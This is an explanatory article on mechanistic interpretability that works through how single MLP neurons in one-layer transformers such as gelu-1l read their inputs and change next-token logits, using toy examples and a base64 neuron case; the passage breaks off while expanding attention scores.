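# Reverse engineering single neurons in one-layer transformers

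## What is a neuron in a one-layer transformer, and why study one alone?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Large transformers do this in many layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons.

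Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's learned weights what computation it performs, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers made progress on attention first and found neurons much harder to understand. A one-layer transformer is the simplest place to study them, because an analyst can trace a neuron's inputs and outputs largely by multiplying weight matrices.

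### From text to prediction in one layer

After the text "keep it in", a likely next token is "mind". To predict the next token, the model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix W_E, and adds a position embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's position. (Some models bring in position during the attention step instead.) The sum, x_0, is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Components read from it through a linear projection and write to it by addition, and each component's output stays there unless another cancels it.

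Next come the attention heads, which work side by side. Each head carries out two steps. The first settles where the head looks. At position i, the head compares the current vector with the vector at every position j up to and including i, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, A(i, j). The second step settles what the head copies. The head multiplies each vector it looks at by its OV matrix, W_OV, and adds the weighted average of the results to the stream at position i. With the contributions of all heads h added, the stream in the middle of the layer is

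x_mid(i) = x_0(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · W_OV,h · x_0(j)

In the example, a head at "in" might put most of its weight on "keep" and copy information that makes "mind" more likely. The weighting and the copying are separable because, once the attention pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it copies from.

The MLP then reads x_mid, at each position on its own. For a single neuron the calculation is short:

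z = w_in · x_mid + b

a = σ(z)

Here w_in is the neuron's input direction, b its bias, z its pre-activation, σ the activation function and a the activation. The neuron adds the vector a · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is its output direction. All the neurons do this in parallel, the MLP adds one constant bias vector, and the resulting residual stream is x_final. The unembedding matrix W_U turns x_final into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to give the probabilities.

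Real models also apply LayerNorm, which centres and rescales a vector before it enters a component. The equations above leave it out, as do those of Elhage and colleagues, because everything in LayerNorm except the rescaling can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The rescaling varies from one text to the next, which limits what we can learn from the weights alone.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
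|---|---|---|
| d, V | width of the residual stream; number of tokens in the vocabulary | single numbers |
| W_E | embedding | d × V |
| x_0, x_mid, x_final | residual stream after embedding, attention and MLP | d |
| A_h | attention pattern of head h | positions × positions |
| W_OV,h | OV matrix of head h | d × d |
| w_in, w_out | input and output direction of a neuron | d each |
| b, z, a | bias, pre-activation, activation of a neuron | single numbers |
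| W_U | unembedding | V × d |

### What makes a neuron a unit

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the whole MLP as W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out. A neuron's input direction is one row of W_in, and its output direction is the matching column of W_out. The activation function σ in that work is GELU, as in many language models. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A pre-activation of 2 becomes about 1.95, and one of −2 becomes about −0.05. GELU therefore leaves strongly positive inputs nearly unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero, and its output never drops below about −0.17.

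Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, describes a neuron as a sum of evidence in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. The neuron adds up evidence that some feature, meaning a property of the text such as being in French, is present, and it fires if the total crosses a threshold set by the bias. Nanda applies this picture only to neurons that stand for one thing.

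A neuron's input and output directions lie in the same space but need not be similar, so a neuron can read one property and write something quite different. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose two directions point nearly opposite ways, which would let a neuron read information and then erase it from the stream.

Neurons are singled out over other sets of directions because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the MLP's activations would change the model's behavior. The residual stream has no special coordinates, since rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The activation function therefore makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons. This alignment is not guaranteed, and superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, makes it less likely.

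### Why one layer is a special case

In a deep model, every later attention head and neuron can read a neuron's output from the residual stream, so the neuron can influence the prediction by many routes. In a one-layer model, only the unembedding comes after the MLP. If we ignore LayerNorm, the neuron adds a · W_U w_out to the logits, which is proportional to its activation a. No later attention step can move its output to other positions, so the neuron affects the prediction only at the position where it fires.

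The last MLP of any transformer has the same direct path to the logits, as the 2021 framework points out, but in a deep model its input is more complicated. A neuron in layer 96 reads a stream that 95 layers have written to. In a one-layer model, x_mid holds only the current token's embedding, its position, and whatever the heads have copied from other embeddings. No neuron feeds another, because they all read the stream at the same point. For a given attention pattern, the pre-activation is therefore the bias plus one term for each path by which each token reaches the neuron.

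The attention pattern changes with the text and is not a linear function of the embeddings. To handle this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record the attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, everything before the neuron's activation function is linear.

Another advantage is that the chain starts and ends with tokens, which people can read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Softmax Linear Units* that an interpretable neuron in a one-layer model therefore amounts to an end-to-end rule of the model's behaviour, in which certain kinds of text make certain tokens more likely. Describing a neuron in the middle of a deep model would require referring to other neurons whose meaning is uncertain.

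### Where the question came from

The 2021 framework, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, dealt mainly with transformers that have attention but no MLPs. With zero layers, such a model is just W_U W_E, and it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding a layer of attention lets the model also learn what the framework calls skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the pair makes more likely, as in "keep … in mind". By the framework's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to.

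The same analysis exposed a defect in attention heads that neurons might be there to correct. A single head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in". This happens because the head's effect is the product of how strongly it attends to "keep", which depends on the current token, and what it copies from "keep", which does not. A neuron could in principle avoid this, because its threshold allows it to fire only when "keep" and "at" are both present and then promote "bay" alone.

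The authors compared their understanding of their one-layer model to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. No algorithmic mystery remained, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of one head's effects on the logits has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

They had left the MLP out partly to keep the account of attention simple and partly because they had had much less success with it. They called this a major weakness, and with good reason, because MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. An appendix nevertheless set out how to analyze a neuron in a one-layer model, with expressions for both its input and its output side. The obstacle was that they lacked neurons that seemed to mean anything.

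*Softmax Linear Units*, published in June 2022, introduced SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. The researchers trained models with SoLU and first explored a one-layer model, where they found, among others, a neuron for base64, a way of encoding data as text. They could guess a neuron's purpose from the passages on which it fired, then check the guess against the tokens it promoted. On this basis, they wrote that they could now reverse engineer a full one-layer transformer, including its MLP.

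Nanda, who also worked on that paper, was more reserved at the end of 2022. In a list of two hundred open problems for the field, he wrote that no one had yet published an example of a fully understood transformer neuron. The two statements can be reconciled because the June paper matched the text on which a neuron fired with the neuron's effect on the logits, but did not derive the firing from the weights. Its authors also said they were not very confident in most of their theories of neurons.

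Two of Nanda's problems define the subject. The first is to see how far a really deep attempt to reverse engineer a neuron in a one-layer model can get. The second, more specific problem is to find a neuron that seems to represent some feature, work out from the embeddings and attention heads which direction in x_mid should signal that feature, and compare that direction with w_in. Nanda advises choosing a feature that is hard to capture with word pairs or skip-trigrams, since otherwise the model has little need for a neuron to represent it.

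The comparison tests a description of a neuron against something other than the examples that suggested it. A poor match could mean that the description is wrong or that the neuron does something else as well. But a neuron can detect its feature well without matching perfectly. If a second, common feature points partly the same way in the residual stream, a detector makes fewer mistakes when its input direction tilts away from the second feature. Nanda later made this argument about sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't depend on anything specific to them.

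### The case for and against toy models

In his list, Nanda acknowledges that people ultimately want to understand large models, not one-layer ones, but he gives two reasons to study small models. The first is that they may contain mechanisms that recur in large ones. This happened with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. The 2021 framework found them in two-layer models, and they later appeared in every model that Nanda and his colleagues examined. The second reason is that researchers learn how to do reverse engineering by working on small models, including which concepts help and which tools fail. Nanda was less sure of this reason because some techniques that work well on toy models carry over badly. He guessed that enough would transfer to justify the effort, provided that people kept checking whether it did.

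The induction head is a strong precedent for attention but a weaker one for neurons. It also needs two layers, so a one-layer model cannot contain it. The case for neurons therefore depends more on the second reply.

### The public models

To make such work possible, Nanda trained and released twelve small models, documented in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. They have one to four layers and are either attention-only or have a GELU or SoLU MLP. The two that matter here, gelu-1l and solu-1l, have a residual stream of width 512. Nanda trained each on 22 billion tokens, 80% of them web text from the C4 dataset and 20% Python code. He gave models of equal depth the same initial weights and the same order of training data, so that differences between them reflect the activation function. Around 200 training snapshots are available for each. The models are unlikely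 to work properly unless the input starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token. Another model, solu-1l-pile, was trained on 15 billion tokens of the Pile, a more varied dataset.

The model gelu-1l has 2,048 neurons, four for every dimension of the residual stream. Each has 512 input weights, 512 output weights and a bias, so the neurons have about 2.1 million parameters in total. The weights file, in Nanda's *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code*, is 213 megabytes, or roughly 53 million parameters at four bytes each. The neurons account for about 4% of the model, compared with the two thirds typical of deep transformers. Most of the rest is the embedding and the unembedding.

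Anyone can load the models with TransformerLens, an open-source library that Nanda created. Older tutorials use its HookedTransformer class, which still works, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* now direct new code to its successor, TransformerBridge. The mathematics differs slightly between gelu-1l and solu-1l. In gelu-1l, a neuron's activation depends only on its own pre-activation, as in a = σ(z), while in solu-1l it also depends on the pre-activations of the other neurons.

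## How does a neuron change the prediction of the next token?

Whenever a neuron in a one-layer transformer fires, it multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the logits. The list has one number for each token in the vocabulary. We can compute the list from two sets of weights without running the model on any text.

### From the output direction to the logits

At a given position, the final residual stream is the neuron's contribution plus everything else:

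x_final = x_rest + a · w_out

The model passes this vector through a last LayerNorm and multiplies the result by W_U. Only the rescaling in LayerNorm stands in the way of a simple formula, because the scale depends on the whole vector and therefore shifts a little when a changes. If we hold the scale at the value it takes on the text in question, we can merge it into W_U along with the rest of LayerNorm, and then

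logits = W_U x_rest + a · u, where u = W_U w_out

The vector u is the neuron's direct logit effect per unit of activation. Its entry for token c, u_c, is the dot product of w_out with c's row of W_U. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) also separates u_c from the activation a, for neurons in deeper models. It calls u_c the static score of a token, because the input text doesn't affect it, and a the dynamic coefficient.

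With the scale fixed, the contributions of all the neurons to the logits simply add up:

logits = W_U x_mid + W_U b_out + Σ_k a_k · u_k

Here k indexes the neurons and b_out is the MLP's constant bias vector. If one neuron raises the logit of "mind" by 0.8 and another lowers it by 0.3, together they raise it by 0.5, whatever the other neurons do.

Contributions to probabilities don't add up in this way. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, each with probability 0.5. A neuron that raises the first token's logit by 2 brings its probability to 0.88. A second neuron with the same effect on the logit brings it to 0.98. The first neuron seems to have contributed 0.38 and the second only 0.10, but counting them in the other order would swap these contributions.

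### The change in a token's probability

Let p_t be the probability that the model would give to token t if this neuron's activation were zero and everything else stayed the same. The neuron multiplies each token's exponentiated logit by exp(a · u_t), and softmax then divides by the new total. The new probability of token c is

p_c · exp(a · u_c) / Σ_t p_t · exp(a · u_t)

and the change in its log-probability is

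Δ log p_c = a · u_c − log Σ_t p_t · exp(a · u_t)

The first term is how much the neuron pushes up the token itself. The second is the same for every token, and it grows when the neuron pushes up tokens that were already likely. A token therefore gains probability only if the first term is larger than the second. Geva and colleagues write that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative score lowers it, but this treats the softmax total as constant, when the neuron changes it.

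As an example, we use a small model with a residual stream of width 3, a vocabulary of four tokens, and a neuron whose output direction is w_out = (1, 0, −1). We take the normalisation scale to be 1. For the token "Zx", whose row of W_U is (2, 0, −1), the direct logit effect is 2 · 1 + 0 · 0 + (−1) · (−1) = 3. The table gives the direct logit effect for all four tokens and shows how an activation of 0.5 changes the prediction when the tokens start out equally likely.

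| Token | Row of W_U | u | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zx | (2, 0, −1) | 3 | +1.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Q9 | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | +1.0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| the | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| cat | (0, −1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The second term of the formula is log 2.04, or about 0.71. The log-probability of "Zx" therefore rises by 1.5 − 0.71 = 0.79, which multiplies its probability by 2.2.

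Now suppose that the rest of the model gives probabilities of 0.90 to "Zx", 0.08 to "Q9" and 0.01 to each of the others. The same activation still adds 1 to the logit of "Q9", but the probability of "Q9" falls from 0.08 to 0.05. The second term is now 1.45, because the neuron raises the logit of "Zx" the most and "Zx" already had most of the probability.

The effect on the odds also grows faster than the activation. An activation of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "Zx" against "the" by exp(2.5), or about 12, while an activation of 1 multiplies them by exp(5), or about 148. Doubling the activation squares the factor, so weak activations affect the prediction much less than proportionally.

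Researchers often rank neurons by how much each one raises the log-probability of the right answer. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a method for editing facts stored in a model, scores neurons this way and treats the scores as approximately additive. The formula suggests that this approximation is good while the token remains unlikely and gets worse as the token becomes more likely. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to a token's logit and leave the other logits unchanged. If the token starts at a probability of 0.001, the first neuron raises its log-probability by 1.99 and the second by a further 1.95. If it starts at 0.5, the increases are 0.57 and 0.11.

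### Reading the list

A real neuron's u has tens of thousands of entries. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so only the differences between entries matter, and the usual first step is to subtract the mean. In the small model the mean is 0.5, which leaves 2.5, 1.5, −2.5 and −1.5. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, instead shifts the values so that the median is zero. A few extreme tokens affect the median less than the mean. Both shifts make neurons easier to compare, but the sign of an entry still doesn't reliably show whether the token's probability rises or falls, as "Q9" demonstrates.

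The next step is to sort the tokens by the neuron's effect on their logits and look at both ends of the list. Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin describe the typical result in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024). They studied a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's activations into many more directions than the model has dimensions, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature. For most directions, the logit effects roughly follow a bell curve, with some outliers that are often related. Usually the outliers make sense at only one end, and we can't know beforehand which end it will be, since some neurons mainly make tokens less likely.

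The most useful summary statistic for sorting through thousands of neurons is kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. Suppose a neuron's effects on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve, except for 50 tokens that lie ten standard deviations above the mean. Those 50 tokens increase the variance by a tenth, but they increase the kurtosis from 3 to about 11. High kurtosis is therefore a good sign that a neuron affects a small set of tokens much more than the rest.

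*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses such statistics to sort neurons by their effect. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and a longer tail on the positive side. One of them raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons also have high kurtosis, but their longer tail is on the negative side. One of them lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. Partition neurons have a large variance because they raise or lower the logits of most of the vocabulary. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't, so both ends of the list are meaningful.

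Suppression neurons, which lower the logits of certain tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token is one of those tokens than when it isn't. The researchers suspect that a neuron that suppresses years fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons with different effects on the logits together produce a better-calibrated prediction. These examples come from deeper models, but the arithmetic is the same for any neuron whose output goes straight to the logits.

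Some tokens appear at the ends of the list for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. The entry u_c depends on the length of the token's row in W_U as well as its direction, so a token with a very long row will get an extreme value from many neurons. In the small model, "Zx" has the largest entry partly because its row is the longest. By cosine, which ignores length, "the" is the token most closely aligned with w_out, though its row points in exactly the opposite direction. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses cosines in its statistics on trends across layers. One can also compare a token's entry with the values it gets from all the other neurons.

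Tokens that hardly ever occurred in training cause a different problem. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo detect such tokens by their rows in the output embedding, which point in similar directions. If a neuron's output lies along that shared direction, it raises or lowers all their logits together, and they fill one end of the list. They look like a coherent group, but they almost never occur as the next token. Bricken and colleagues leave out extremely rare and unused tokens for this reason.

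Even among ordinary tokens, a large entry may have no practical effect. If a token has a probability of one in a hundred million, adding 3 to its logit makes it about 20 times as likely, but still very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues found an example when they compared features, again from sparse autoencoders, in two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. One feature in each model fired on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and predicted the full stop that follows it. The two features fired almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, yet their lists of logit effects were negatively correlated. Only the full stop had a large entry in both. The researchers suggest that the feature's effect on tokens that other components have already made implausible may not matter.

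It also helps to look beyond the top ten tokens. For one of Bloom and Lin's features, the top ten suggested a preference for tokens made of a space and two capital letters. When they plotted all the all-caps tokens in the vocabulary alongside the rest, the feature seemed to promote all-caps tokens in general. This method requires guessing the right set of tokens in advance, and the set may contain errors. In another test, the feature did not promote "Viking", "Ring" or "String", which the tagging software had wrongly labeled as verbs ending in "-ing".

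### When the activation is negative

So far we have assumed that the activation is positive. With GELU, it can drop to about −0.17 when the pre-activation is near −0.75. A negative activation reverses the signs in the neuron's list. In the small model, an activation of −0.17 raises the probability of "the" from 0.25 to 0.36 and lowers that of "Zx" to 0.15. This effect is weaker than that of a strong positive activation, but it is too large to treat the neuron as off.

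Many analyses nevertheless treat GELU as if it were ReLU, an older activation function that outputs zero for every negative input. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether the difference matters in three large language models. In each layer, they picked the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve, and set those pre-activations to zero whenever they were negative. The models became much worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. When they did the same to the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to alter 20% to 50% of each layer to make the models equally bad at predicting text.

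This is good evidence that large models use the negative side, but we can infer little from it about the size of the effect in a model like gelu-1l. The three models have many layers, and Kong and colleagues found that small errors accumulated from layer to layer. The models also use gated neurons, which multiply the output of the activation function by a second weighted input. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one, so it may either add or subtract its output direction. In gelu-1l, the reversal can never exceed 0.17 times the list. Many small reversed contributions can still add up, so anyone who reads u for a gelu-1l neuron should check how often its activation is slightly negative.

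### The base64 neuron

The best-known example of this reading is a neuron that Elhage and colleagues found in the one-layer SoLU model in *Softmax Linear Units*. It appeared to fire precisely on base64 text. Base64 writes arbitrary data using only upper- and lowercase letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". For example, "cat" becomes "Y2F0". Such strings look random to a reader and often occur in web addresses.

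The researchers then multiplied the neuron's output weights by the unembedding. The tokens the neuron raised were fragments of random-looking, mixed-case strings, and these fragments rarely occur inside words. The tokens it lowered included common English words. The small model above is a simplified version of this, in which "Zx" and "Q9" represent base64 fragments and "the" and "cat" represent English.

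It makes sense for a model to devote a neuron to base64, because no table of word pairs can predict the next piece of a random string. Once the model has recognised the kind of text, though, it can shift probability from English tokens to base64 tokens. How much it should raise each token's probability depends on how common that token is elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues, who found a base64 feature in their own one-layer model, give the example of "fr", which can be part of a base64 string but also abbreviates "French". Such a token may already have a fair probability from its other uses, so a small increase is enough, while a fragment that occurs almost only in base64 needs a much larger one.

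This is what Elhage and colleagues mean by an end-to-end rule. They write that on base64 text "the next token is more likely to be base64 as ...". The rule links the text that goes into the model to the text that comes out, with no other neuron to interpret in between. It describes a tendency, because the final prediction also depends on the other neurons, the attention heads and the current token's direct effect on the logits.

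The paper mentions two more neurons from the same model. One corresponds to text in capital letters, and the other to a number followed by a comma, as in the first part of "12,500". The same kind of rule could apply to both, since more capitals are likely after a word in capitals, and a group of three digits is likely after "12,". The paper discusses the logit effects of these two neurons in less detail than those of the base64 neuron, so there is less evidence that they follow such rules.

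All three descriptions have the same weakness on the input side. The researchers mainly looked at passages on which a neuron fired strongly, and they warned in a later note that such passages reveal little about what the neuron does when it fires weakly. SoLU models also apply an extra LayerNorm after the activation function. The researchers interpreted the number before this LayerNorm, but the number after it multiplies w_out.

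### Why a second reading is better evidence

A person who looks for a common theme in twenty passages will usually find one. The list of logit effects provides a check because it is computed from w_out and W_U without using the passages, while whether a passage makes the neuron fire depends on the embeddings, the attention heads and w_in. If an analyst decides from the passages that a neuron detects base64, and then finds base64 fragments at the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, the choice of passages is unlikely to explain the match.

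An analyst can also read too much into the list. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns among the 30 highest tokens of each vector, counting a pattern only if at least four tokens shared it. In GPT-2, the students assigned 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% when the vectors were random. Related tokens tend to have similar rows in W_U, so even a random direction can bring a few of them to the top together. A theme in the list is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is much stronger evidence if the analyst named the theme from the passages before looking at the list.

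Most neurons do poorly on this test, so the base64 neuron in the SoLU model is not typical. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe neurons and autoencoder features using text on which they were active. Claude then had to judge from each description whether a given token was among those the neuron or feature promoted most. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for the features but only 58% for the neurons. Bricken and colleagues also looked for a base64 neuron in their own model, but the closest match also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. It raised the logits of base64 tokens somewhat, but raised those of other tokens, such as the endings of file names, much more.

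Some researchers now begin with the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) interprets autoencoder features from weights alone, then tests the interpretations by ablating the features. Liu and Deng object that methods based on activating text assume every feature has a meaning to be found in that text.

Checking which next tokens a feature makes more likely can also correct a description that fits the passages it fires on fairly well. One of Bricken and colleagues' features is better described as predicting the rest of a noun phrase in mathematical text than as detecting the word "the". It fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, but it also fires on words like "special" and "this", and it makes nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter" more likely to come next. The noun-phrase description accounts for all of these words.

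But even when the two readings agree, more than one description can fit. When Bricken and colleagues trained a larger autoencoder on their model, one base64 feature split into three. One fired mostly on letters within base64 strings, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text. All three predicted plausible base64 tokens. The logit effects did distinguish the digit feature from the letter feature. The digit feature gave much less support to further digits, because the tokenizer would normally have combined two digits in a row into a single token. The third feature differed in the kind of string it fired on, which the researchers discovered only by decoding the strings.

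## What makes a neuron fire?

A neuron's activation varies with the text and multiplies a fixed list of logit effects. The activation depends on the pre-activation, z = w_in · x_mid + b. Since x_mid contains only embeddings and what the attention heads have copied from them, we can write z as a sum, with one term for each route by which a token affects the neuron.

### Splitting up the pre-activation

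Let t be the current token, at position i, and let s be the token at position j, where j is any position up to and including i. We write e_t for the embedding of t and p_j for the position embedding at j. Putting these into the equation for x_mid and multiplying by w_in gives

z = b + w_in · e_t + w_in · p_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · w_in · W_OV,h (e_s + p_j)

The terms before the double sum are the bias, the effect of the current token and the effect of its position. The double sum adds the contributions of the attention heads. For each head and each position, the contribution is the attention weight times the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the vector that the head copies from that position.

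As with the logits, we hold the normalisation scales at the values they take on the text in question. LayerNorm rescales the vector at each position before the heads read it, and rescales x_mid before the neuron reads it, so we hold both kinds of scale fixed. A head's attention weights sum to one, so its internal bias vectors have the same effect wherever it attends, and we can count that effect as part of b.

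The derivation also applies to first-layer neurons in deeper models, because their inputs also depend only on embeddings and one round of attention. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses the same expression for the heads' effect on first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers.

### One table for each route

The term w_in · e_t depends only on the current token, so we can compute it in advance for the whole vocabulary. This gives a table, T_0, of how much each token raises or lowers z when it is the current token. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) call such a table a de-embedding. They computed it for transcoders, which are wide substitutes for an MLP, trained to produce the same output with few hidden units active at a time. For one unit in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the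 top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". All are pieces of European surnames, most of them Polish, which suggests that the unit generally fires on such names.

The tables for the heads work the same way, once we move the OV matrix to the other side of the dot product:

w_in · W_OV,h e_s = (W_OV,hᵀ w_in) · e_s

The vector W_OV,hᵀ w_in acts as a further input direction, which applies to whatever head h attends to. Its dot product with every embedding in the vocabulary gives a table T_h. Position embeddings have shorter tables of their own, with one entry per position. If we leave those aside, the pre-activation is

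z = b + T_0(t) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · T_h(s)

A neuron's tables can rank tokens quite differently. Suppose T_0 gives high scores to digits, and one head's table gives high scores to currency signs. The evidence for firing is then strongest at a digit when that head is attending to a currency sign, which would suit a neuron that responds to sums of money.

How many numbers are involved for gelu-1l depends on its vocabulary size and number of heads. The description of its tokenizer, *gpt neox tokenizer digits*, gives a vocabulary of 48,252. The model has eight heads, as does each layer of GELU-4L, the four-layer model from the same family that Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

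| What we compute for gelu-1l | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Current-token table for one neuron | 48,252 |
| Eight head tables for one neuron | 386,016 |
| All nine tables for one neuron | 434,268 |
| All nine tables for all 2,048 neurons | about 890 million |

Computing one neuron's tables takes about 220 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The tables for all the neurons contain about 17 times as many numbers as the model has parameters, so they are highly redundant. All nine tables for a neuron come from its 512 input weights and from matrices that it shares with every other neuron. Each head also works in a small part of the residual stream. If the eight heads divide the width of 512 equally, as is usual, a head can pass on only 64 numbers per position. These numbers carry all the information that any neuron receives through that head about the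 tokens the head attends to.

The zero point of a table is arbitrary. If we add 1 to every entry of a head's table and subtract 1 from the bias, z stays the same on every text because the attention weights sum to one. So it makes sense to subtract each table's average and add it to the bias. If the average is weighted by token frequency, the new bias is roughly the pre-activation on ordinary text, and the entries show how far each token moves z from there. The entries for some whitespace tokens may be meaningless, because these tokens are duplicates that may never have occurred in training, and their embeddings may be little more than random starting weights.

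The current-token table is rarely enough to describe a neuron. Of the 41 units that Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret in a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, only 6 appeared to fire on a single token regardless of context. Units that deep in a model receive more contextual information than neurons in a one-layer model, but even in gelu-1l, some very simple features depend on context. Its tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, so "2013" is four tokens. T_0 has only one entry for "3", whether the digit is part of a year or a phone number, so a neuron that detects years would have to get the rest of its evidence through the heads.

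### The input side of the small model

We now complete the small model from the previous section, whose neuron raises the logits of the base64 fragments "Zx" and "Q9" and lowers those of "the" and "cat". We give the neuron the input direction w_in = (1, 1, 0) and a bias of −1.5. The model has no position embeddings and a single head, whose OV matrix is the identity, so the head copies embeddings unchanged.

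| Token | Embedding | Score as current token (T_0) | Score through the head (T_1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zx | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Q9 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| the | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| cat | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The embedding of "Zx" differs from its row in W_U, which is (2, 0, −1). Janiak and colleagues note that GELU-4L also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. A neuron's input tables and its output list can therefore rank tokens differently even if w_in and w_out are the same. Here the two base64 fragments score alike on the input side, but "Zx" scores higher on the output side.

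Suppose the text is "Zx" followed by "Q9", and the head at "Q9" divides its attention equally between the two tokens. The pre-activation is

z = −1.5 + 1 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

If the previous token is "the" instead, the last term becomes −0.5 and z falls to −0.5. "Q9" contributes both directly and through the head, because the head also attends to the position it is writing to. Its total weight is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the previous token. The next table lists all the combinations, with equal attention in each.

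| Current token | Previous token | z | Activation with ReLU | Activation with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zx or Q9 | Zx or Q9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Zx or Q9 | the or cat | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 |
| the or cat | Zx or Q9 | −2.5 | 0 | −0.02 |
| the or cat | the or cat | −3.5 | 0 | 0.00 |

With ReLU, the neuron fires only when both tokens look like base64. Its activation is then 0.5, the value we used on the output side, where it raised the probability of "Zx" from 0.25 to 0.55. So after two tokens that look like base64, the neuron makes more base64 likely.

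Which token pairs make the neuron fire depends on its bias. Any bias above −2 and up to −1 gives the same pairs. With a bias of −0.5, however, the neuron would fire whenever the current token looked like base64, whatever came before it. The tables would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether the neuron needs one piece of evidence or two to fire.

With GELU, the rule is less simple. When "Q9" follows "the", the activation is −0.15, so the neuron slightly lowers the logits of base64 fragments. More evidence for firing can also lower the activation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which studies a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, notes that GELU falls as z rises to about −0.75 and increases only beyond that point. In the table, changing the current token after "the" from "cat" to "Zx" raises z from −3.5 to −0.5 but lowers the activation. When we read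 a GELU neuron's tables as evidence for or against firing, we should therefore check that z gets well above −0.75 on the texts that interest us.

### Where the attention weights come from

We assumed equal attention in this example. In a real model, each head computes its attention weights from the text, so the sum for z is linear only once we know the pattern. To predict the pattern from the weights, we need a further matrix for each head, W_QK, which combines the head's query and key weights. The score that position i gives to position j is

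S(i, j) = (e_t + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_s + p_j)

Here W_QK includes a constant factor by which models usually scale the scores. A softmax over all positions up to i then turns the scores into attention weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

S(i, j) = e_tᵀ W_QK e_s + e_tᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK e_s + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j

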